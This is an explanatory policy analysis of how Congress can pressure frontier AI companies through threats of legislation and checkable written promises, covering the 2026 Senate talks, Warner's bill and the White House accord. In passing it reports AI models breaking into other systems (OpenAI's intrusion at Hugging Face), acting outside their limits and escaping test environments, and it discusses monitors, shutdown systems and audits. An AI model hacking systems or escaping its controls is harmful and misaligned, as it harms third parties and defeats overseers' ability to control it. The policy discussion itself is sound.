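Suppose a law would cost each of four companies $400 million, and each can spend $50 million on a step that lowers the chance of the law passing by five percentage points. If all four act, the chance falls from 30% to 10%, and each company's expected cost from the law falls by $80 million. But a company's own step lowers its expected cost by only $20 million, so no company acts alone. Each would do best if the other three acted and it did not, because its expected cost would fall by $60 million without it spending anything.

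Companies can solve this by promising together, as several did at the White House on September 29. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voluntary environmental programs did most to dissuade people from seeking strict laws when every company in an industry joined, which suggests why a joint promise is attractive. A joint promise is also easier to arrange among the few frontier developers than in an industry with thousands of companies.

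A legislator can avoid the free-riding problem by pressing one company about something only that company has done. Marsha Blackburn's complaint about Google's Gemma model is an example, because no competitor could fix the model or share the blame. Free-riding also gives a careful company a reason to want a law, which would make its competitors pay for safety too.

### Making the threat believable

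Halfteck discussed three things that can make a threat credible: a commitment the legislator makes beforehand, a reputation for following through, and emotion. An angry or frightened legislator may push a bill even when doing so is politically damaging, so a company can't assume the legislator will give up as the damage grows.

Congress has held hearings on advanced AI since 2023 without passing a general safety law, which weakens its reputation for carrying out threats. It can more easily make a threat believable by showing commitment. *Ruling by bullying*, an article on threats of internet regulation, places threats on a range from verbal pressure to formal steps such as hearings and legislative inquiries. Sponsors can make the threat of an AI bill more believable by publishing the text, recruiting a cosponsor from the other party and getting a date for a markup, because these steps take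 effort and make backing down embarrassing. They can also try to attach the bill to must-pass legislation.

The company will still consider the bill's remaining obstacles. Suppose a bill has a 40% chance of passing the House, a 40% chance of then passing the Senate, and a 30% chance of then surviving the president. Its overall chance is about 5%, so avoiding a law that would cost the company $400 million is worth at most $19 million. If an election raises the chance in the House to 80%, the figure doubles to $38 million, which still doesn't justify a $50 million step. If the chance of surviving the president also doubles, the figure becomes $77 million. These numbers are invented too, but they show why winning one chamber may change a company's behavior very little.

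In September, Republican leaders made the obstacles to legislation plain. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect a vote. Even Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who was helping to write a bill, said he would see "if it gets any traction."

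Congress was also making too many threats at once. Members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A company that wanted to prevent a law could not tell which bill to worry about, or which voluntary step would satisfy enough members to stop it.

### The case against governing by threat

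Halfteck saw advantages in threats, because companies know their own technology and can change their rules quickly. But he concluded that legislators should not use threats at all, because the long-term damage to democracy outweighs the gains. A threat lets a few members obtain a change that a majority might have voted down. The president gets no chance to veto it, and the courts have no statute to review.

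A well-informed company has little reason to obey members of Congress who could never pass their bill, which weakens the objection about majorities. But a company may misjudge the bill's chances, or give in to avoid bad publicity. Threats are also hard to challenge in court. *Ruling by bullying* observes that American courts have set standards for such pressure only when a company resisted it or an affected third party sued, and both are rare.

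Halfteck proposed instead that Congress pass a law aimed at outcomes or risks, delay its effect and make it expire under set conditions. For example, Congress could require independent testing of frontier models from 2028 and let the requirement lapse if a review found it unnecessary. Companies would have time to prepare, and they could not dismiss the threat as talk because the law would already exist. However, sponsors would have to win the votes at the start, which most sponsors of AI bills have been unable to do.

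People who want binding rules also object that a successful threat makes a law less likely, since the company acts to avoid one. In the example above, the company spent $50 million to reduce its risk of a law that would cost it $400 million, and the public got the cheaper measure. If the company later abandons the measure, legislators have to build support for a law again.

### The Senate talks and the duty of care

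The three senators negotiating the leading bill were well placed to make a threat credible. Thune, a South Dakota Republican, controls the Senate floor. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Commerce Committee and can schedule a markup. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota could help bring the Democratic votes the bill would need to reach 60. Roll Call reported that their draft built on a bill Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

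Cruz had canceled a markup planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The talks sped up in September, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made AI risk a national story. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

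The draft centered on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan wrote that companies would have to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan was summarizing earlier reporting by Rozen, who relied on unnamed aides and lobbyists. No text had been published, so the terms may have changed from week to week.

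A duty of care suits a technology that changes quickly, because Congress does not have to list every safeguard in advance. Companies have to respond to new dangers even if the statute does not mention them. MeriTalk reported that an earlier bill from Blackburn applied the same idea to chatbot developers.

The duty is weak because it relies on the word "reasonable," which Reuters could not get anyone to define. Courts often judge what is reasonable by what other companies in the industry do, though they don't have to accept common practice as good enough. If the handful of frontier developers all tested their models lightly, each could cite the others as evidence that light testing was normal. The duty would be much stronger if an agency wrote standards or ran its own tests.

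The main dispute was over who would run the tests. Klobuchar said developers should have to work with government experts to verify and test their models. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were skeptical because they feared the result would let the industry police itself.

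It was also unclear which dangers a bill would cover. Cruz wrote on X that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A bill limited to those would not have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, even though that incident had helped put AI safety on the Senate's agenda.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not one of the negotiators and made her concerns public on September 9. Two days later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators differed over how far to go, but still described the draft as the most likely route to a law in 2026. By September 16, the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut," according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress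 had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said the senators did not yet have a bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

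The stall shows that a company can learn little about a bill's chances from the seniority of its authors. Thune could have given the bill floor time, but he could not settle its terms. Trump had also suggested that he would not sign new AI rules, which gave Republicans less reason to make concessions. A company following the talks would have had good reason to prepare for a law in the second week of September, but could reasonably have relaxed by the end of the month.

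### Warner's bill of September 29

On the day the stall became public, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gave its main terms:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Frontier developers would give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
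- They would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner called his September bill "as pared down as possible," but its notice period was more than twice as long as the one in the Secure AI Development Act, which he had introduced in July. The July bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would fine a company at least $100,000 for each day that a model stayed available in breach of the rules. At the minimum rate, that comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer might decide to pay. The September bill also went well beyond Trump's executive order, under which developers can volunteer up to 30 days of early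 access.

The reporting deadlines would help less than their precision suggests, because a company cannot report an incident it has not found. Anthropic did not notice its first incident for about three months. Counting the 30 days from discovery would do nothing about poor monitoring, but counting them from the incident itself could put a company in breach of the law without its knowledge. A drafter could count from discovery and separately require a minimum standard of monitoring.

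Cruz objected, which stopped the bill. Warner very likely expected an objection, because the chair of the relevant committee was writing a rival bill. But a request for unanimous consent takes little floor time and makes an opponent give reasons in public. It does not measure support, because one objection has the same effect as 50, so it would be misleading to say that the Senate rejected the bill. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on October 1 that Warner planned to continue. Two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, had passed the Senate.

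### Cruz's objections and the replies

Cruz said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar. He had four objections to Warner's.

He thought it gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges." Recent events gave his concern some support. In June, a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models. A board with permanent power over releases could cause such withdrawals more often, perhaps for political reasons.

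Supporters of regulation draw a different conclusion from such episodes. The department already has this power but uses it without published safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said her own AI bill would put responsibility for safety in the Commerce Department "out in the open where the public can see it." On the Senate floor, Brian Schatz, who cosponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the biggest stock offerings in history would voluntarily regulate themselves when their profits were at stake.

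Neither reply fully addresses the role of judges, which depends on whether the government or the company has to go to court. If the government must win a case before it can stop a release, a company may release a dangerous model while the judge is deciding. If the board can block a release first, the company could lose months of sales because of a mistake. Congress could let the board delay a release briefly and require a judge's approval to extend the delay. Cruz's own draft included a power to block models, so he and Warner were closer on this point than the exchange suggests.

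Cruz also objected to the process, saying that Congress should not write AI laws "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a strong bill needed to involve both sides. This was a fair criticism, since Warner was asking all 100 senators to accept a bill that did not yet have a number and had not gone through a committee markup. But Cruz had canceled a markup himself, and he was negotiating without his committee's senior Democrat on a draft that the public could not read. Warner answered that everyone he had spoken to, in both parties, thought Congress needed to act. He argued that if Congress got safety wrong, it might never get the chance to deal with AI's effects on work or national security.

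Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Thune, a fellow Republican, had answered this concern two weeks earlier, saying that Congress could put guardrails on the most serious threats without harming the country's position in the race. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, supported Warner's bill as part of an approach that would "help us maintain control." Giving the board 45 days with each model would delay releases slightly, and a company that planned for it could do other work in the meantime. The delay would do more harm if a foreign competitor released a similar model during those weeks.

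Some Republicans wanted to start with the industry instead. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina, disagreed with Trump's claim that the danger was a hoax. He wanted companies to work out how to regulate themselves and what consequences violators should face. Congress could then write some of those rules into law. This approach would use the companies' knowledge, but it would also let them set the starting point for legislation.

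Cruz's remaining objection was that Warner's bill did not address what he called "the burgeoning patchwork of state laws." This was the hardest difference to settle because it concerned what the companies would get in return for accepting federal rules.

### Preemption, and why a company might want the bill

The formula assumes that a law would cost the company money, but a federal law that overrides state laws might save it money. Suppose a company expects compliance to cost $300 million under differing state rules or $200 million under a single federal one. It would save $100 million if the federal bill passed, so a legislator who threatens to pass the bill is threatening to do something the company wants. The company would fear that Congress will do nothing, or will pass federal rules and leave the state ones in place.

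This helps to explain OpenAI's position. In September it asked for mandatory national rules, and it supported a Senate draft that would block states from enforcing their laws on certain AI risks. OpenAI may believe that the country needs binding rules, and it could be right even if its position also saves it money. But its support does not show that it gave in to pressure from Congress. Anthropic was skeptical about the same talks, so the companies did not all value the bill in the same way.

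The case for preemption is that a developer usually sells the same model throughout the country. If one state's testing rules are stricter than another's, the developer has to meet the stricter rules everywhere or make separate versions. A large state can in effect write rules for people who can't vote there. National security is also a federal responsibility, and states have no classified knowledge of weapons to test a model against.

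The opponents' main argument is that states acted when Congress did not. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders, dated September 16, whose signers included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen. They asked for binding government standards, independent audits of every advanced model, and a federal floor, meaning a minimum that states could exceed. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards." Cantwell also opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, which leaves room for a deal if it is strong.

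California's law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If Congress overrode it and only required companies to publish a framework, a company could violate its own framework without breaking any law. A weak federal statute could therefore protect the public less than no federal statute would.

A federal floor would satisfy the letter's signers, but the bill would lose much of its appeal to a company like OpenAI, which would have to meet both federal and state rules. The two sides tend to disagree more about whether states can add their own rules than about whether federal standards should exist.

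Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed a compromise in June. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp. They released it with four other House members, two from each party. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI." The draft would have left some state AI laws in place, including New York's rules on AI in advertising and California's on chatbots and deepfakes, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

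The three-year limit on overriding state laws helps Congress bargain, because companies have to ask for the override again when it expires and Congress can then look at how they have behaved. They would need nothing more from legislators if the override were permanent. An aide negotiating such a bill should also check when each part takes effect. If the override started at once, companies would face no rules while an agency wrote the federal standards, which may take a year or more. The bill could keep state laws in force until those standards are ready.

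### What the next Congress can take up

Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI during the lame-duck session, or sooner if there was a catastrophe. If Congress passes nothing by January 3, sponsors will have to start again, but they will have existing bill texts to choose from.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would oversee it |
|---|---|---|
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Create a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models; override some state laws | Commerce Department and federal courts |
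| Warner's September bill | Require access 45 days before release, safety plans and incident reports | A new board in the Commerce Department |
| Cantwell framework | Require federal standards, continuous testing and an audit before release | National Institute of Standards and Technology, with other agencies and outside testers |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Test advanced models for dangerous behavior | Energy Department |
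| Obernolte and Trahan bill | Require public safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | Commerce Department |
| Lieu and Moran bill | Require a "kill switch" and allow the government to order shutdowns | Department of Homeland Security |
| Sanders and Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development | A new Cabinet department |

Cantwell's framework is likely to matter most in the Senate. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on October 7 that she might return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate, which they did. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards, to write rules for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Her list of dangers is longer than Cruz's. It covers cyberattacks,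 weapons, loss of human control and AI agents that escape their test environments, so it would include the July incidents.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says companies should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets the standards. Testing would continue afterwards. An aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model can help design a weapon, and outside groups might test whether it deceives its operators. Cantwell had cosponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards earlier in 2026, so her position hardened within the year.

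The framework is still a list of principles and may become more than one bill. Cantwell's staff had not decided on penalties, though the aide mentioned both civil and criminal ones. The framework is a weaker threat than a finished bill, but a chair who can schedule a markup can make it a stronger one fairly quickly. Cruz will remain in the Senate, and even in the minority he could block a request for unanimous consent, as he did in the majority.

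Josh Hawley is a possible Republican partner for the Democrats. On the day Cruz objected, Hawley argued in *The Washington Post* for mandatory testing of models before release and said he planned a bill to make AI companies liable for harm. Liability needs no new agency, because people who are harmed can sue. It also makes a careless company pay more than a careful one, which reduces free-riding. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. Liability therefore works better for ordinary harms than for the disasters that worry most supporters of these bills.

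Hawley already has a testing bill with Richard Blumenthal. It would make the Energy Department set up a testing program within 90 days and would fine companies that refused to take part at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The Senate referred it to Cruz's committee in September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). The bill would be a convenient starting point for Cantwell because it has a Republican sponsor and finished text.

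She would have to decide which models to cover. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A company can easily check whether it has passed that number, but a smaller and more efficient model could be just as dangerous. Warner's July bill (Senator Warner's office, 2026) instead covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could modify to do so. This definition is tied more closely to the danger, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

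In the House, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their June draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it also cut the time for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and would create a public register of frontier developers. Three of the bill's four definitions of a critical incident do not require anyone to have been harmed, so companies would have to report some near misses. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

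On November 19, 26 House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to propose and endorse legislation, and to convene developers, independent experts and officials to brief members soon after a serious incident (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or schedule votes, so its influence will depend on whether members can agree on one bill. Seven of the 26 are Republicans, far fewer than the 32 or so that Democrats would need to override a veto.

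## Getting the promise in writing

A legislator who cannot pass a bill may still get a company to make a promise. What the promise is worth depends largely on its wording. A company that sincerely promises Congress something and later changes its mind has not lied, so the law against false statements offers little help. An aide should therefore settle the wording before the legislator announces a success.

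### What makes a promise checkable

A checkable promise includes an action, a date, a measure of success, someone outside the company to verify the result, and a consequence if the company fails.

In August 2026 OpenAI told House Democrats that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities." The company could have kept that promise by assigning one engineer to the project. The members could have proposed this wording instead, with details invented here for illustration:

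> By December 31, 2026, OpenAI will have a system that automatically stops any test within 60 seconds of a model reaching the internet without permission. METR will trigger the system 20 times without warning the staff who run the tests, and publish the results by January 31, 2027. If the system fails more than once, OpenAI will suspend all tests of that kind until the system passes a new trial.

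Because the promise has a deadline, a committee can raise any delay at a hearing as a breach. METR can compare the results with the 60-second limit. METR also needs the right to publish without OpenAI's approval, or the public may never hear about a failure.

The consequence is usually the hardest part to get because, without a law, the company has to agree to its own penalty, as in this example. A legislator can also ask the company to put the promise in its published safety framework. California requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the state might then be able to enforce a promise the company made to Congress.

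A company's lawyers will accept a vague promise more readily than an exact one. A narrow measure can also miss the danger, since the shutdown system could pass all 20 trials and still fail to detect a model that got out by a route nobody had tested. Even so, a modest promise that outsiders can check is usually more useful to a committee than an ambitious one that they can't.

The text should also state how the company may change it. When Bernie Sanders quoted pledges against Anthropic and Meta in August, both companies had already replaced them. If they had promised 60 days' public notice of any change, Congress would have had time to object.

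Getting a promise in writing doesn't help if the text is secret, like that of the administration's framework for reviewing models. Leading AI companies accepted the framework at a White House meeting in early August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated September 9, advocacy groups asked President Trump to release the framework. Without the text, members of Congress cannot tell whether a company that releases a model has kept its side of the arrangement.

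### The White House commitments of July 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made public promises to the Biden administration. They agreed to test the security of their products before release, share information, invest in cybersecurity and make clear when AI had generated content, according to The Record's *Warner calls on Google, OpenAI, others to commit to AI security safeguards*. They also promised to publish "transparency reports" on what their systems could do and which uses were inappropriate, according to a summary by CDIA, a trade association for the consumer data industry.

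The promise to publish transparency reports was the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published one. The testing promise was much looser. The companies agreed to make sure their products were safe before release, but they did not agree on what test result would count as unsafe, so each could decide for itself.

The dates were vague too. The White House wrote in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) that the companies were making the commitments "immediately," which gave a start date but no deadline for finishing work such as a system for watermarking AI-generated images.

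The promises about particular models also left out every model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. JD Supra's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* pointed out that they covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier." It found no enforcement terms either, though it noted that a company could risk legal action by breaking a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can act against companies that deceive consumers.

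#### What senators asked for

Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had written to ten chief executives on April 26, and five of their companies later signed the July commitments. *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse* (2023), published by his office, includes his 16 questions, which he wanted answered by May 26. Most were too open-ended to be much use. A company could have answered his request for "an overview of your company's security approach or strategy" with marketing material. His question about which security standards the company followed, if any, was better because outsiders could check the answer.

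In his office's *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (2023), Warner welcomed the commitments on the day the White House announced them, but said that "we need more than industry commitments" and called for some regulation. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) reported that Amy Klobuchar likewise said "congressional action is needed."

Three days later Warner sent President Biden a list of improvements, which his office published in *Warner Calls on Biden Administration to Remain Engaged in AI Regulation* (2023). He wanted the promises to also cover less capable models, because people use those more widely and so misuse them more often. He also wanted promises to protect consumers, for example from fake intimate images and real-time facial recognition.

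Finally, he asked for closer contact between the companies and the government on security threats. AI companies had admitted they would not know how best to report a suspected break-in or a foreign government's misuse of their tools. A promise to report incidents is therefore incomplete unless it names who will receive the report.

On August 16 Sen. Mark Warner wrote to the seven signatories and to six companies that had not signed, according to his office's *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (2023). Two of the six, Scale AI and Stability AI, joined a second round of commitments on September 12. His letters may have helped, but six companies he had not written to in August joined the same round, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). This suggests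 that the White House did most of the recruiting.

Warner's requests would have made the commitments broader but not much easier to check. He did not ask the White House for deadlines, measures of success or outside verification of the promises.

### The accord of September 29, 2026

Three years later, six companies signed another set of promises at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." Trump signed it with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and xAI's Elon Musk. Trump then posted it on his Truth Social account, where the public can read it.

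Trump called the accord "morally binding," which in practice means nobody can enforce it in court. It consists mainly of "four layers of controls and audits," which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out one by one.

#### Internal controls

Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. The monitoring must cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The companies also promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways," as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*.

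The promise about hacking is the easiest part of the accord to check, because the victim of a break-in can report it. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face would have clearly breached that promise. So would Anthropic's incidents, which numbered four by then, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

The monitoring promise is harder to check. It requires "robust" controls, but the signatories did not define "robust" or name a level of danger at which a company must stop. OpenAI's own safety framework is more specific.

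#### The internal team

Each company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An outsider could confirm that the team exists but would find it much harder to learn whether executives listen to it. At OpenAI, executives reportedly dismissed two employees' warnings before the Hugging Face breach.

A team that could warn executives but not stop a test might still satisfy this clause. The promise would be stronger if the team could stop a test without executives' approval and had to tell the board whenever executives overruled it.

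#### The external auditor

Each company must also "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended." The company can choose the auditor, who does not have to publish anything. The clause sets no date for the first assessment and no minimum level of access.

The words "as intended" weaken the clause further, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company plans to review its models' activity once a week and does so. The auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended, although a model could do a lot of damage between reviews. An auditor needs a standard set by someone other than the company to judge whether the control is good enough.

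#### The board committee

An independent committee of each company's board must receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes any problems. Directors can demand answers from a chief executive in a way that employees can't. But OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security when the Hugging Face breach happened. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who challenge him.

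None of the four layers requires a company to send these reports to Congress, a federal agency or the public. The layers also give no role to the committee of about ten people that Trump suggested would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

Members of Congress could fill some of these gaps by writing to each signatory and asking it to name its auditor, give the date of the first assessment and say whether the auditor may publish the results. A company that had taken the accord seriously could answer quickly.

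#### The accord and Warner's bill

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill, and Ted Cruz blocked it. The two texts deal with many of the same risks.

| | Accord | Warner's September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each company; the signatories also meet regularly to agree on best practices | A new board in the Commerce Department |
| Who sees the model, and when | An outside auditor assesses the company's controls, with no deadline and no guaranteed access to the model | The new board, at least 45 days before release |
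| Incident reporting | To a committee of the company's own directors | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |
| Penalties | None | The board's standards would be enforceable; Warner's July bill set fines of at least $100,000 a day |
| Status | In effect since September 29 | Blocked in the Senate on September 29 |

Warner's earlier bill was much more exact about access than the accord is. According to PolicyRisk, it would have required developers to give the National Security Agency each model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and details of how the model runs. Under the accord, a company could decide that an auditor needs only to interview its staff.

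Warner had also become stricter about incident reporting. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) reported that his July bill would have created only a voluntary system. He introduced it on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and by September he wanted reporting to be mandatory. The accord came after the same incidents, but none of its four layers requires a company to report future incidents to anyone outside the company.

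### The case for self-regulation

Trump told reporters that the companies have their own reasons to be careful, because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the accord set expectations and that the industry's leaders would provide oversight and transparency. Trump also said he would "never stifle" AI, and described its development as a race with China that had no second place.

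In the accord, the companies also wrote that each of them is responsible for developing its technology safely and in a way that earns the confidence of customers and the public. Huang likewise said that trust is earned through safety.

This is partly true. A company whose models keep breaking into other people's computers will probably lose customers and face lawsuits. But much of the damage falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face, so the company may accept more risk than the public would. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." No company could pay for harm on that scale, so the fear of losing its business is too weak a deterrent.

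It is also unclear how the companies would police each other. They agreed to hold regular meetings, but none of the four layers lets one company inspect another. A company would gladly expose a rival's failure, but it usually wouldn't learn of the failure before anyone else.

Speed is a better argument for voluntary commitments. When the 2023 commitments came out, ITIF argued in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) that companies and officials can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws. The events of September 2026 support that view, since the six companies had a signed text while the Senate's negotiators still had no agreement. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions unanswered.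 Speed matters less, though, if the companies are slow to carry out what they signed, and the accord set no deadline for the four layers.

### The case for binding standards

On September 16, thirteen days before the accord, ARI published a coalition letter whose signers anticipated many of the accord's flaws. The 20 organizations and five individuals who signed it ranged from the progressive Demand Progress Action to the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

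The signers acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but objected that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." They wanted binding standards, mandatory audits, and more examination of models before deployment, and said other measures, including whistleblower protections, also deserved attention.

Their strongest point was that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies follow "even their own commitments." The replies to the House letters support this, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said how often its models had acted outside their limits.

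The signers were less convincing when they wrote that experience had proved "time and again" that technology companies cannot set their own safety rules, because they gave no examples from other products. They also didn't propose a standard or name an agency to write it, which senators have found difficult to do. But they were right to ask for a government standard as well as an audit, because even a compulsory audit under the accord's wording would only compare a company's controls with its own intentions.

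### Why the companies signed

One reason, which Zuckerberg stressed at the White House, was the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The companies had a practical interest in that confidence. Rugaber and colleagues reported that data centers faced bipartisan local opposition, and that Trump said the executives had agreed to ease it by supporting schools or reducing energy costs. Anthropic and OpenAI were also trying to attract investors that week.

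Companies may also have signed because they feared the executive branch. The Center for American Progress called the government's use of export controls against Anthropic in June "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models." It was writing about the government's review of models, but the same threat could have made it hard for a company to refuse Trump in September. This is plausible, but no signatory has confirmed it.

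The evidence that Congress was the reason is weaker. Zuckerberg, Amodei and Huang did not mention a bill in the remarks that Axios and the Associated Press quoted from the day. The Senate talks had already stalled, and Johnson, who controlled the House schedule, was at the White House to support the voluntary approach. If the companies feared a law, it was probably one that a later Congress might pass.

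Signing also required little new from some of the companies. OpenAI had already let outside researchers investigate its breach, and Anthropic had announced an independent review a month earlier, so their signatures may be weak evidence of how much pressure they felt. Any signatory without an outside evaluator had more to do.

### Whether an accord takes the place of a law

People who want binding rules worry that a voluntary accord gives legislators an excuse to stop. Some reactions to the September accord justify that worry. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu described him as treating the accord as if the work were done. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US would stick to self-regulation. A member of Congress who opposed new rules could now argue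 that the signed accord made them unnecessary.

By September 16, the chance to pass a Senate bill before the election had largely gone, and the negotiators had other disagreements, so the accord was not what stopped the bill. At most, the accord made it easier not to take the talks further.

The 2023 commitments are a mixed precedent. The Biden administration presented them as a temporary step while it worked on regulation. CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) quoted its director of studies, Paul Scharre, who said they "must lead towards future binding regulations." Three months later Biden issued an order with testing and reporting requirements, so the promises had not prevented binding rules. But Congress never put those requirements into law, so Trump could revoke the order in 2025. Voluntary promises may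 have reduced the urgency in Congress, but it had plenty of other reasons to do nothing.

Trump attached no such plan to the 2026 accord. On the day he signed it, he promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails." The signatories conceded only that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ..." They did not say when, or what would have to happen first. Amodei was more open to going further and called the accord "a start."

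In the accord, all six companies wrote that the controls and audits were "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone," and Congress can still use that sentence. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, had already described voluntary commitments as among the "building blocks" of a federal system. A senator could draft a bill with the same four layers, add a deadline, a government standard and a penalty, and ask each company whether it would support the bill. Each company that agreed would make the bill easier to pass, and any that refused would have to explain why something it considers critical to safety should remain optional.

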